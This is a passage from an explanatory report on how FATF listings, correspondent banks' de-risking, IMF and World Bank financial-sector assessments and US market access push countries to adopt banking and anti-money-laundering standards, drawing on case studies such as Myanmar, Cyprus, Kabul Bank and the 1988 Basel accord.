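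The FATF has even more discretion over deadlines. Vietnam's plan expired in May 2025, and a year later all ten items still needed work. In October 2026, when Vietnam was 17 months overdue, the FATF expressed "significant concern" and gave it until February 2027 to show tangible improvements, after which it will "consider next steps". Myanmar was put on the black list 13 months after its deadline. Cameroon, Haiti and South Sudan have also missed all their deadlines, and in June 2026 the FATF offered them only encouragement. Some of the difference is fair, since Cameroon and Haiti have made more progress and Haiti's government barely controls its capital. But Vietnam is a big exporter, and enhanced checks on it would cost companies in FATF member countries a lot, which probably makes the FATF more patient.

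The FATF has repeatedly postponed the date on which it will consider countermeasures against Myanmar. In October 2025 the date was February 2026, according to *FATF Public Statements* (2025), a notice from Malta's regulator, the FIAU. The next version, circulated by Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026), moved it to June. The June statement moved it to October, and the October statement moved it to February 2027. The threat has always applied only "if no further progress" is made, and in June the FATF credited Myanmar with some progress, including more seizures of criminal property. The two remaining items are more analysis from Myanmar's financial intelligence unit and laundering cases that match the country's risks.

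On the last day of the October plenary, Reuters published *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), in which a senior Japanese official and a second source said that Tokyo wanted the FATF to drop the enhanced checks on Myanmar, which would make business easier for the many Japanese companies that had stayed after the coup. The second source said that at least one other major Asian country was also pushing for removal. Myanmar stayed on the list, and the FATF president said that the new statement was stronger on scams run from the country.

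Japan's government denies part of this. In a written answer to an opposition lawmaker on 27 November, it repeated that it had not lobbied for Myanmar's removal from the list, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *ミャンマーのFATFリスト除外、政府「働きかけた事実ない」 答弁書、今後の対応は答えず* (2026). It declined to say whether it had proposed easing the enhanced checks, moving Myanmar to the grey list or postponing countermeasures. The denial therefore covers only part of the Reuters story, which was about the enhanced checks as much as the list. Myanmar's four-month extension is equally consistent with a quiet Japanese request and with the FATF's practice over the previous year, and nobody outside the plenary can tell which explains it. The government also declined to say what position it will take if countermeasures come up in February 2027.

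## How banks enforce the rules by cutting off correspondent accounts

When an FATF listing hurts a country's banks, the harm comes mostly from correspondent banks abroad, each of which decides whether to keep serving them. The FATF itself closes no accounts. A foreign bank with an account at a correspondent bank is called the respondent. Regulators call it de-risking when a correspondent ends or restricts business with a whole class of customers instead of managing the risk case by case.

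### One payment through New York

The Ugandan importer from the earlier example owes a supplier in Ohio, say, $40,000. Ugandan law requires the importer's bank in Kampala to know its customer and to report anything suspicious. The bank sends its payment instruction to New York over SWIFT, the messaging network that most international payments use.

Before the New York bank pays, its software checks the names against American sanctions lists and looks for payments that are unusual for the Kampala bank. The New York bank must also pass on details of the payer under the "travel rule", which FinCEN issued in 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* describes this rule as a central American requirement for wire transfers. The supplier's bank in Ohio then runs its own checks. Smets (2025), a senior BIS official, pointed out in the speech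 *Cross-border payments* that every bank in the chain carries the same burden, which duplicates effort and adds delay.

If the importer turns out to be a front for a drug gang, Ugandan authorities can punish the Kampala bank. American authorities have little hold over a bank with no American branch, but they can fine the New York bank if its controls were poor. The heaviest penalty can therefore fall on the New York bank, which has never met the importer and knows very little about it.

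Penalties can run to billions of dollars. HSBC paid a then-record $1.9 billion in December 2012 over money laundering. According to *Broken Relationships*, a study of correspondent banking and trade by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), the French bank BNP Paribas received an $8.9 billion penalty in June 2014 for violating American sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside $1.1 billion for it. The US Department of Justice also made clear that year that American courts could try any transaction, anywhere, that threatened the integrity of the US financial system.

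### The arithmetic of a small account

Take a small respondent that brings a New York bank $90,000 a year in fees and in earnings on its balance. Checking its ownership, watching its payments and investigating alerts cost $60,000. Suppose also that one small respondent in 200 lets dirty money through, and that each of these bad accounts carries a 1-in-50 chance per year of a $200 million fine. The New York bank cannot tell which accounts are bad, so it has to spread the risk over all of them:

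expected fine per account = 1/200 × 1/50 × $200m = $20,000 a year

In this invented example, the account earns the New York bank $10,000. When the FATF puts the respondent's country on the grey list, the bank's managers revise their guess to one bad account in 100, which doubles the expected fine. A large respondent in the same country is five times as likely to cause a fine because it handles more payments.

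| Per year | Small respondent before listing | Small respondent after listing | Large respondent after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $90,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| Reviews and monitoring | $60,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected fine | $20,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Result | +$10,000 | −$10,000 | +$550,000 |

The bank estimates that 99 of every 100 small respondents are still honest after the listing. Each honest one would earn the bank $30,000 a year if the bank could identify it. Better checks are therefore worth buying only if they cost less than about $29,700 per account (99 × $30,000 ÷ 100). If a proper audit costs $35,000, the bank makes the most money by closing all 100 accounts, even though the FATF has not asked it to and it has no objection to 99 of the customers.

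The bank could raise its fees instead, and many have. In late 2019 Borchert and colleagues surveyed local banks in 28 economies in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and nearby regions. Those that still had correspondent services reported that the cost had risen by an average of 35% in two years. An increase of that size would make the small account in the table worth keeping.

But small respondents may be unable to pay it, and managers cannot calculate the risk of a fine as precisely as the table implies. BNP Paribas's penalty was eight times the amount it had set aside. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) adds that a correspondent in a small country often has few other services to sell to help cover the account's cost.

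### How far the network has shrunk

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks hosted by the BIS, have used SWIFT messages to track the decline in active correspondents. They count correspondents separately for each pair of countries, so a bank that deals with five countries counts five times.

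On this measure the network shrank by 15.5% between 2011 and the end of 2017, with declines of 23% for dollar business and 20.8% for euro business, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018), a report on FSB data. The total decline reached 22% in 2019, according to the CPMI, and about a quarter by 2022, according to the trade publication Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience*.

The official annual count ends with the 2022 data. The CPMI and SWIFT had promised the FSB an annual review only until 2023, and the CPMI treated the 2022 data as completing that commitment. Trade Treasury Payments reports that the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025 while business became more concentrated in a few large banks. That is plausible, but no official annual series covers those years to check it against.

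The total value of payments kept growing while the number of correspondents fell. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) found in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* that the number of country pairs with any direct SWIFT payments fell from 10,800 in 2011 to 9,800 in 2018, about half as much as the number of correspondents. Most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active relationships, according to CPMI's *New correspondent banking data*. So most countries kept their access but had fewer correspondents competing to serve them, and a typical payment now probably passes through more banks.

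### Why the banks left

The World Bank (2015) surveyed banking authorities, large international banks and local banks. About half of the authorities and three-quarters of the large banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. The banks gave commercial reasons, such as low profits, as well as regulatory ones. In a later FSB survey cited by Rice and colleagues, about 40% of banks gave a change in business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said the accounts were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22% named compliance or reputation.

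These answers are hard to separate, because a New York banker who closes the small account in the table could truthfully tick "unprofitable" or "compliance". In Borchert and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondent banks chose an option that combined the two, saying the business was too small to justify the cost of additional checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement of the rules against money laundering, and only 3% blamed weaker demand from their own customers. However, the survey asked the banks that lost the accounts, and they may not know the real reason.

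Instead of relying on stated reasons, Rice and colleagues compared each country's loss of correspondents between 2012 and 2018 with its growth, trade, corruption and standing with the FATF. The average loss was 24%. Countries that the FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more, while a short spell under monitoring had a weak effect, if any. Countries that experts and businesses rated as more corrupt also lost more correspondents, and countries with faster growth lost fewer. The number of years a country had spent under US sanctions did not have the expected effect, and some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents.

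This preliminary analysis cannot show that the listings caused the losses. A country that stays on a FATF list for years usually also has weak banks and a weak government, which would worry correspondents even without a listing. But the pattern is consistent with correspondents reacting more to serious, lasting failure than to a brief listing. Correspondents also pulled back from almost every country, including many that the FATF had never criticised.

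### What exporters lost

Correspondent banks pass on payments for trade and also handle letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the exporter once it has proof of shipment. This lets a buyer and a seller do business even if they don't trust each other.

Borchert and colleagues measured how losing these services affects exporters. They surveyed 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey to find out which had lost correspondents and when. They then mapped the banks' branches and compared exporters in towns where at least one branch had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had yet. The main sample covers 23,751 firms in 706 towns and cities from 2011 to 2020. The comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have developed alike. The researchers' main method showed no significant difference between the groups in the years before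 the losses, but a second method showed small differences.

In the year of the loss, firms in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than the comparison firms, and after four years the gap was 35.2 points. Two years after the loss, their export revenue was 53% lower. Domestic sales made up only part of this, and after four years the firms employed 11.8% fewer people.

A later version matched each firm to its own main bank. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a reprint of a column by two of the researchers, reports that affected firms were 5.2 percentage points less likely to export at first and 19.8 points less likely after four years, when their export revenue was down 57%. The effects were largest for small and young firms and for clients of banks that had few correspondents to begin with. The latest abstract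 of *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues (forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*), adds that some firms closed.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The four-year effect on the likelihood of exporting fell from 35 percentage points to 20 when the researchers matched firms to their own banks instead of by town. If anything, the effect should have grown, because firms whose own bank lost a correspondent should suffer more than the average firm in town. Although the samples contain thousands of firms, the correspondent losses involve only 23 banks. If a few of those banks were in trouble for some other reason, their clients' exports could have fallen anyway. The researchers control for the health of local banks, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

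They also ran a rougher test, comparing industries across 17 countries, and found that export growth was about 8 points lower where many correspondents had left. A World Bank study of eight emerging markets, which Rice and colleagues cite, found only limited effects on whole economies because local banks coped with fewer and more expensive correspondents. Small exporters could lose heavily without much effect on a whole economy, but an 8-point difference in export growth is harder to reconcile with the World Bank's finding.

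Hungary was not on any FATF list in the years Borchert and colleagues studied, but its exporters could still lose their banking links abroad if a foreign bank decided that a Hungarian bank's correspondent account was no longer worth keeping.

### Islands, migrants and charities

Places that offer banks little business have lost the most correspondent relationships. Between 2011 and 2022 the number fell by 62.6% in Melanesia and 54.0% in Polynesia, compared with about 28% in South-East Asia, according to Trade Finance Global's *Correspondent banking relationships dwindle in the Pacific Islands*. In the Caribbean, the Bahamas, Belize, Dominica, Jamaica and St Vincent and the Grenadines each lost more than 40% of their correspondent relationships between 2011 and 2020, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Not every Caribbean country handled fewer payments as a result, but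 in all of them payments became concentrated in fewer correspondents.

That concentration becomes dangerous when only one correspondent is left. Some banks in small island states have one relationship with a bank in a major economy, or none, according to a literature review, *The Trend Of “De-Risking” In International Finance*. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* warns that there are so few correspondents that the whole Pacific financial system is at risk. Using data on banks' deposits with each other, Rice and colleagues found no route into eight destinations, even through two intermediaries. Four Pacific islands had no route out either. The data don't cover deposits between smaller countries, so a few of these places may have had links that the researchers missed.

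Migrants' families depend on the same accounts to receive remittances. According to Smets, sending $200 abroad cost an average of 6.5%, or $13, in early 2025, while the United Nations target is 3%. Fees have fallen in most countries even as correspondent banks left, but every country where fees rose between 2012 and 2018 had lost correspondent banks.

Many migrants use money-transfer firms, which need bank accounts themselves. In 2013 the British bank Barclays moved to close the accounts of many such firms. One of them, Dahabshiil, which carried money to Somalia, had to go to court to keep its account open while it looked for another bank. Remittances made up more than a quarter of Somalia's economy at the time. The FSB warned that banks' retreat could make laundering and terrorist financing harder to track, since people who lose a bank may turn to unsupervised channels (South China Morning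 Post, *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*).

Charities that work in war zones look risky in compliance checks because they send money to places with armed groups, often in irregular amounts and through small local partners. The FATF contributed to the problem, because until 2016 its Recommendations described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. It then dropped the phrase and asked countries to concentrate on the charities actually at risk. In 2025, CGAP, a group that works on access to finance for poor people, still listed non-profits and refugees among those hurt by de-risking in *FATF's revised inclusion guidance*.

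### Remedies

In August 2016 the US Treasury and the federal banking agencies tried to reassure banks. They published a fact sheet stating that American banks have no general duty to investigate the customers of their foreign respondents, and that about 95% of the compliance failings examiners find are corrected without any penalty. Both points should have lowered the fines banks expected. Yet the number of active correspondents fell by 4.1% in 2017, faster than the average since 2011. Nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the fact sheet, but a statement from bank supervisors does not bind the Department of Justice, which had prosecuted BNP Paribas, so bankers still had reason to fear prosecution.

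Pooled checking reduces review costs by keeping each respondent's documents in one shared database, so that every correspondent doesn't have to collect them separately. The African Export-Import Bank launched such a platform, Mansa, in 2018. In a BIS project called Mandala, the sender's bank runs the checks once and issues a proof of compliance that the other banks in the chain can verify. So far the project has tested this on sanctions screening and capital controls. If pooling halved the $60,000 of review costs in the table, the listed small respondent would go from losing $10,000 to earning $20,000. But a correspondent that relies on a shared file is still liable for its own failures, so a cautious one may repeat the checks.

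Governments could also pay correspondents to stay. A subsidy of just over $10,000 a year would keep the account in the table open, and that is almost certainly less than the exports at stake. In late 2024 Australia's government agreed to guarantee up to A$2 billion of the Australian bank ANZ's business in the Pacific, and ANZ agreed to stay for at least ten years. The Pacific Islands Forum's project is seeking a regional solution. Borchert and De Haas, in the column that IPP Media reprinted, favour government-backed trade finance as a stopgap while respondents improve their controls. Public money works best when it covers running costs but not fines, because covering fines would remove correspondents' reason to check.

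At its plenary in February 2025, the FATF replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout its Recommendations. The FATF (2025) defines a proportionate measure as one that fits the level of identified risk and effectively reduces it. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025) explains that the changes drew on more than 140 responses to a public consultation and were also meant to encourage simpler checks where risks are low. In June 2025 the FATF issued new guidance that shares countries' experiences without prescribing a single model, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025).

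Regulators who want to allow simpler checks can cite the new wording, and it may help someone opening a first bank account with few documents. It will probably do less for the Kampala bank. CGAP notes that the guidance does not explain how to avoid overcautious responses to the FATF's mandatory rules, such as Recommendation 16 on the information that must accompany a payment. The 2016 change of wording on charities is not an encouraging precedent either.

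### Why the FATF cannot steer the banks

The FATF gets most of its power over non-members from banks that it neither pays nor supervises. It can tell banks that a grey listing does not call for enhanced checks, but it cannot compensate them if they follow that advice and a prosecutor later disagrees. Authorities fine banks for handling illicit money but hardly ever for turning away legitimate customers. As long as that is true, banks in doubt will tend to close accounts, however the Recommendations are worded.

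Correspondent banks rarely have to explain account closures in public, so the FATF cannot easily tell whether an account closed because of its list, concern about sanctions or cost-cutting. The effect of a listing on a country's capital inflows is somewhat easier to estimate. If the FATF could guarantee that grey-listed countries kept all their accounts, bankers in those countries would have much less reason to press their governments for reform.

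The FATF also does not control the penalties that banks fear. Borchert and colleagues credit the 2014 penalty against BNP Paribas with accelerating the retreat from correspondent banking. The United States imposed that penalty under its own law because the bank had broken American sanctions. The FATF had no say in the case, and exporters in Hungary and Bosnia whose banks lost correspondents in the following years had no say either. American authorities can also order banks to stop dealing with a named foreign bank.

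## How IMF and World Bank assessments carry the standards into national policy

The Basel Committee leaves the grading of non-members largely to the IMF and the World Bank. Nearly every country belongs to these institutions, and Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty has long given it the right to examine its members' economies. IMF economists visit each member, normally once a year, and report to the Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent all member countries.

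### From the Asian crisis to the standards reports

Many banks failed in Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997 and 1998, and the IMF's yearly reviews had largely missed how weak those banks were. The IMF and the World Bank responded in 1999 with the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which reviews a country's whole financial system. According to the IMF, the two usually work together in developing countries, where the IMF covers stability and the World Bank covers financial development. In rich countries the IMF works alone.

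The same year, the IMF and the World Bank started the Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes, each of which compares one country with one international standard. The reports came to cover 12 areas, including bank supervision, accounting and insolvency law. For bank supervision, they adopted the Basel Committee's text unchanged. This saved them from writing a competing standard, and it made a club's document the benchmark for about 190 countries.

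In 2000 the Financial Stability Forum, the predecessor of the FSB, sorted 42 offshore centres into three groups by the quality of their supervision and asked the IMF to assess them. Some were territories with no IMF membership of their own. The IMF ran a separate programme for offshore centres until 2008, when it merged the work into the FSAP. The IMF added the FATF's standards to its assessments under the 2002 deal that ended the first blacklist, and made assessment against them permanent in 2004. The IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2023) records its directors calling the fight against money laundering "integral to the Fund's mandate".

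### Who has to take part

Until 2010 every FSAP was voluntary, and rich countries seldom had one. In 2010, after a financial crisis that started in the United States and Europe, the Executive Board made stability assessments compulsory for 25 jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors. These covered almost 90% of the global financial system, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 10/357*. The IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP* reports that the list grew to 29 in 2013 and 47 in 2021. Assessments are due every five years for 32 of the 47 and every ten years for the other 15. The IMF publishes the names of members that are more than 18 months overdue.

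Unlike the FATF's grey list, compulsory FSAPs fall mainly on large financial centres, many of them Basel Committee members. A small country outside the Committee can decline an assessment, but it may also have trouble getting one when it wants it. The IMF (2021) put its recent output at 12 to 14 FSAPs a year. Compulsory assessments, which cover 32 jurisdictions every five years and 15 every ten, take up about eight of those. That leaves four to six a year for some 145 other IMF members, each of which would wait 24 years or more between assessments at that pace.

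### An assessment against the Basel Core Principles

The Basel Core Principles are 29 statements about what a good bank supervisor does and what it should demand of banks, and they are much broader than the capital rules. Principles 1 to 13 cover the supervisor's powers and conduct, and the other 16 cover matters such as bank governance, bad loans and lending to insiders. The BIS's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) calls them "de facto minimum standards" for every country.

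The supervisor should first assess itself. Two experienced supervisors from outside then read the laws, the internal manuals and, where secrecy law allows, the supervisor's own files on individual banks. They also meet bankers, auditors and ministries. Much of their work is checking whether anybody uses the powers in the statute. Under Principle 1, for example, they check whether the supervisor can penalise a bank that breaks the rules, and under Principle 11 whether it does so promptly.

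Each principle has essential criteria, which apply to all countries, and some also have additional criteria for countries with more complex banks. By default, assessors grade a country only on the essential criteria, but the country can choose to receive ungraded advice on the additional criteria or to be graded on both. Assessors give each principle one of four grades.

| Grade | When assessors give it |
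|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all the applicable essential criteria without significant deficiencies |
| Largely compliant | The shortcomings are minor, and the authority is clearly able and willing to fix them |
| Materially non-compliant | The shortcomings are severe even though formal rules exist, or practice is clearly weak |
| Non-compliant | The country has done nothing substantial, misses several essential criteria, or supervises in a plainly ineffective way |

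The BIS says the gap between the second and third grades is deliberately wide, to force assessors to make a clear statement.

Greece has no seat of its own on the Basel Committee, but one such review examined how the Bank of Greece oversees the country's smaller banks. Toby Fiennes, a former British supervisor, carried it out. According to Dnews' *IMF Flags Weaknesses in Bank of Greece Supervision of Non-Systemic Banks*, Greek rules had no overall limit on what a bank could lend to its own insiders and defined insiders more narrowly than the Basel Committee does. The IMF recommended widening the definition to include senior executives' close relatives and affiliated companies, and capping total lending to insiders at 25% of a bank's common equity, the strongest form of capital.

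Even countries on the list of 47 do not have to be graded on all 29 principles. The 2026 assessment of Austria, another outsider, covered only the supervision of smaller banks, according to the IMF's *Austria Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note on Selected Issues in Banking* (2026). For Principle 29, on the criminal abuse of banks, assessors may rely on a recent FATF evaluation and check only what supervisors have done about its findings, so one club's evaluation can affect the grade on another club's standard.

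Readers rank countries by their grades, although the BIS warns against it because a country with only small, simple banks is held to a lower standard than one with global banks. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported in 2006 that users of the ratings, including the assessed governments, may already have been overlooking the detail behind them.

At the end of a visit, the team gives the authorities a confidential summary. A stability report then goes to the Executive Board, usually together with the Article IV report. IMF teams visited Canada in late 2024 and February 2025 and finished their report on 1 July. The Board concluded the matter on 18 July without meeting, under what IMF (2025) calls the "lapse-of-time procedure". The IMF presumes that a government will publish the report, but publication is voluntary, unlike that of a FATF evaluation. A government can also ask the IMF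 to remove market-sensitive passages.

### How a finding acquires force

An FSAP has no penalties attached. Its findings gain force through three other things the IMF does: yearly surveillance, technical assistance and lending.

In surveillance, the Article IV team asks the government what it has done about the recommendations. When the Board concluded its 2026 consultation with Saudi Arabia, for instance, it noted progress on the 2024 FSAP, including a new crisis-preparedness framework, and the Saudi central bank publicised this as praise (SAMA, 2026). Governments feel pressure because they must answer the question every year, in a report that other governments read.

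Follow-up on FSAP findings fades quickly. Oura and Towe (2021), in *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review*, a background paper for the IMF's Board, measured the share of Article IV reports that discussed the results of the FSAP's stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe recession. The share was 90% in the year of the FSAP, 47% a year later and 15% after two years. Part of the drop is reasonable, since banks' balance sheets change. But the recommendations on law and supervision stay relevant for longer, and follow-up on those was uneven too. Germany's reports included a detailed appendix on its response two years in a row, while India's 2018 report contained mostly encouragement for the government to continue.

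Technical assistance helps countries draft rules and provides training. An IMF mission advised Ghana's central bank on its rules for banks big enough to endanger the whole financial system. According to MyJoyOnline's *Conduct regular assessments of systemic importance of Ghanaian banks*, its advice included reviewing the list of such banks every year, publishing it and requiring the banks on it to hold extra capital. A government is free to ignore this advice, but a central bank that asked for help designing a rule will probably adopt something close to what the experts proposed. Since 2017 the IMF's Financial Sector Stability Fund has supported technical assistance in poorer and fragile states.

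Loans have the most force because the IMF pays in instalments and reviews the borrower's progress along the way. Liberia, for example, passed the fourth review of its 40-month programme in September 2026 (IMF (2026)).

Cyprus is the clearest case of a club standard turning into a loan condition. It belongs to neither the Basel Committee nor the FATF. In March 2013 its two largest banks were insolvent, the government was nearly out of money, and the euro-area countries and the IMF were negotiating a €10 billion rescue, about a tenth of it from the IMF. Some lenders suspected that Cypriot banks were laundering Russian money. After months of resistance, Cyprus agreed to let outsiders examine how its banks checked their customers. The examiners were MONEYVAL, its FATF-style regional body, and the accounting firm Deloitte.

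The lenders put their findings into an action plan against money laundering and attached it to the loan. Cyprus had to make the owners of companies and trusts easier to trace, and supervise banks, lawyers and company administrators according to their risk. Under a separate condition, the central bank took over supervision of the cooperative banks. A poor evaluation by MONEYVAL would normally have led to follow-up reports over several years. Under the loan, the lenders checked progress every few months and could withhold the next payment.

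Few FSAP findings enter national policy through IMF loan programmes, however. Oura and Towe found that documents on these programmes refer to FSAPs less often than ordinary surveillance reports do, and that the references stop sooner. This may be partly because a programme concentrates on whatever caused the emergency, which is often the government's budget, though in Cyprus it was the banks.

### How often governments act on the advice

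In a 2019 survey for the FSAP review, almost 95% of the country officials who replied said their governments had fully or partly carried out the recommendations. When later FSAP teams checked for themselves, they reported somewhat lower rates in countries outside the group of 29 then subject to compulsory assessment. The officials' figure is probably too high, because "partly" can mean very little and the respondents were grading their own institutions. Article IV reports also usually rely on the authorities' own accounts of their progress.

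Even an accurate rate would not measure the IMF's influence because, as Oura and Towe concede, the advice may only have validated what a government already planned to do. The cost test from the first section has the same problem. The evidence from individual countries is a little stronger. Oura and Towe cite case studies for the Independent Evaluation Office, which found that the FSAP was "influential in strengthening the regulatory environment" in Nigeria, which is not a member of the Basel Committee.

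Where governments had not acted, officials in the 29 systemically important jurisdictions most often cited technical disagreement with the IMF. Officials elsewhere more often said that the assessment was too recent or that they lacked staff and skills. Lack of political support was another common reason. People within the IMF disagree about how well it follows up. Most mission chiefs and reviewers who handle Article IV reports (92%) thought that FSAP findings fed into those reports adequately or well, but half of the Executive Directors who responded called the link weak.

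The IMF's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism (AML/CFT)* summarises the latest review of its money-laundering strategy, from 2023. The review found the IMF's principles for engaging with countries "broadly appropriate", and the Board endorsed a stronger focus on how financial crime affects whole economies. The finding concerns the IMF's approach and does not measure how many countries carried out its recommendations.

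### Whether the countries agreed to this

The IMF has a better claim to outsiders' consent than either club, because borrowers have directors on the Board that set up the FSAP and reviews it. By 2014, 144 member countries had requested and undergone an assessment, most of them more than once. The Core Principles also have support well beyond the Basel Committee's 28 jurisdictions. According to Conventus Law, delegates from more than 90 jurisdictions endorsed the 2024 revision at a conference in Basel. Many supervisors also want the assessment, because a finance minister who has refused to fund more inspectors may listen to the IMF. In the 2019 survey, 89% of officials named independent evaluation as a benefit to their own country.

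The United States has about 16.5% of the votes at the IMF, and Liberia has less than 0.1%. The IMF's Board can vote on which countries must undergo an assessment, but not on the content of the Core Principles. The Basel Committee writes them, and the conference in Basel endorsed a finished text.

A borrower also has less choice than the word "request" implies. Cyprus asked for its loan, and in April 2013 its parliament approved the terms by 29 votes to 27. Refusing would have meant default and probably leaving the euro. I would not call that strong consent to the FATF's standards, although the vote was free and the anti-laundering plan was a minor part of a package that also wiped out large deposits. The consent argument is much stronger for a country that can borrow elsewhere and is not on the list of 47, because it can refuse an assessment and lose little.

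### Copied rules and missed crises

Afghanistan's 2003 banking law, which foreign advisers, including the IMF's, helped write along international lines, restricted loans to a bank's insiders. Kabul Bank, the country's largest, still lent about $860 million, more than nine-tenths of its loan book, for the benefit of 19 connected people and companies, much of it through fake borrowers. Its shareholders included a brother of the president and a brother of the first vice-president, which gave examiners good reason not to report bad loans. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in September 2010.

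The Core Principles partly allow for this problem. They list preconditions for good supervision, such as independent courts and competent auditors, that a supervisor can't create by itself. Assessors describe these preconditions without grading them, although a serious weakness may lower the grades on the principles it affects. Greece had a milder version of the same failure. Its banks had to have a minimum number of independent directors from 2025, but the assessor thought some of those directors rarely challenged management.

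Assessments have also missed impending crises. In 2006 IMF staff judged the outlook for Ireland's financial system to be positive, and two years later the government had to guarantee its banks' debts. In August 2008 staff finished updating their assessment of Iceland, in which they warned of growing vulnerabilities but concluded from stress tests that the banking system was resilient. Iceland's three big banks all collapsed that October. Neither country was a member of the Basel Committee.

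An internal evaluation of the FSAP's first ten years helps to explain such misses. It found that assessments had ignored some systemically important institutions and cross-border links, according to *IFI financial sector assessments of limited use* (2009) by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank. Iceland's banks depended on foreign funding, which dried up. The compulsory list and the heavier use of stress tests since then are partly a response, and they help most in the countries on the list.

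Non-member countries with weaker supervisors still depend on an FSAP assessment that comes once in a decade or two. Moldova had one in 2014, the year about $1 billion disappeared from three of its banks, and the next came more than a decade later. The IMF's *Republic of Moldova* (2026) reports that the authorities have notably improved bank oversight since 2014.

The IMF is reviewing the FSAP again, and UA.News' *IMF updates FSAP to account for AI risks* reports that it will check whether regulators have the tools and staff to deal with cyberattacks and artificial intelligence. Christina Papaconstantinou, deputy governor of the Bank of Greece, argued that the yearly Article IV visits should track FSAP recommendations so governments could adjust their policies before the next full assessment.

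## How United States market access and sanctions back the standards

A government that doesn't need an IMF loan can ignore an IMF assessment, but its banks can't ignore the United States as easily, because they need dollars and many want a branch in New York. American officials have used this dependence to get international standards written and to punish foreign banks that don't meet them. They have also used it for purposes that have little to do with any standard.

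### The road to the 1988 capital accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts, and much of Latin America followed. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital. To contain the crisis, the Reagan administration asked Congress for about $8.4 billion more for the IMF. Many members of Congress saw this as a rescue of careless banks and wanted tighter bank regulation in return. The International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983 required American regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks, and directed the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

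American bankers objected that higher capital requirements would make them lose business abroad, especially to Japanese banks, which held much less capital relative to their assets and won over a third of international lending during the 1980s. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, raised this with the Basel Committee in 1984. Its members defined capital differently, and the talks made little progress. In 1986 the Fed and the Bank of England began negotiating on their own, and in January 1987 they published a joint proposal with one definition of capital and one set of risk weights.

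The implicit threat to other countries was that the two regulators could apply their measure to any foreign bank that wanted to expand in New York or London, the main centres of international banking. Japan joined the talks during 1987. The Basel Committee published a draft accord that December and the final text in July 1988. Japan, whose stock market was booming at the time, won one large concession, which let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as capital.

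On one account, the accord corrected a market failure. A regulator who acts alone puts the country's own banks at a disadvantage and leaves them exposed to the collapse of weaker foreign banks that owe them money. Each regulator therefore waits for the others, even though all would be better off moving together. Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the accord instead came out of American domestic politics. Politicians needed to satisfy voters who resented the rescue, and to do so without handicapping American banks. An international rule achieved both by putting part of the cost on foreign banks.

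The strongest evidence for their account is how the deal came about. According to Oatley and Nabors, the other countries agreed only after the United States used its market power to "eliminate the regulatory status quo". After January 1987, Japan could only help write the rule or face one that Washington and London had written without it. But the slow talks before 1987 also fit the market-failure account, since a regulator who favours a common rule may still hold out for easier terms.

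American politicians may have meant the accord to take income from Japanese banks, but it did not do so at first. John Wagster, in a 1996 study in the *Journal of Finance*, found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained roughly a third around the announcements that led to the accord. The losses came after 1990, when Tokyo share prices collapsed and wiped out much of the banks' capital. After the crash, which the negotiators had not planned, Japanese banks cut their lending abroad.

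### Supervision at home as the price of entry

In July 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden enormous losses and laundered drug money. The bank had companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and managers in London, so no supervisor saw the whole group. The bank had also secretly gained control of a large bank in Washington.

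Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in December 1991. Under the act, a foreign bank needs the Fed's approval to open a branch, and the Fed can normally give it only if the bank's home authority supervises the whole group, including its foreign subsidiaries. Supervisors call this comprehensive consolidated supervision. A well-run bank may therefore be unable to enter if its home supervisor is weak.

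The Basel Committee adopted a similar minimum standard for all international banks in 1992, a few months after the American law. The Fed also considers in its approval orders whether the home country's capital rules are consistent with the Basel accord. That gives a regulator outside the Committee a reason to adopt the accord's rules if its banks want to open in New York.

Meeting the condition can take years, as it did for China. Congress relaxed the law in 1996 to let in banks whose home authorities were still "actively working" towards consolidated supervision, and China Merchants Bank got its New York branch on that basis in 2007. The Fed first found that a Chinese bank met the full standard in 2012, when it let the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China buy a small American bank. Chinese regulators had their own reasons for reform, including years of bad loans at state banks, so entry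 to New York was at most one motive among several. The condition puts no pressure on countries whose banks do not plan to expand to the United States.

### Section 311, step by step

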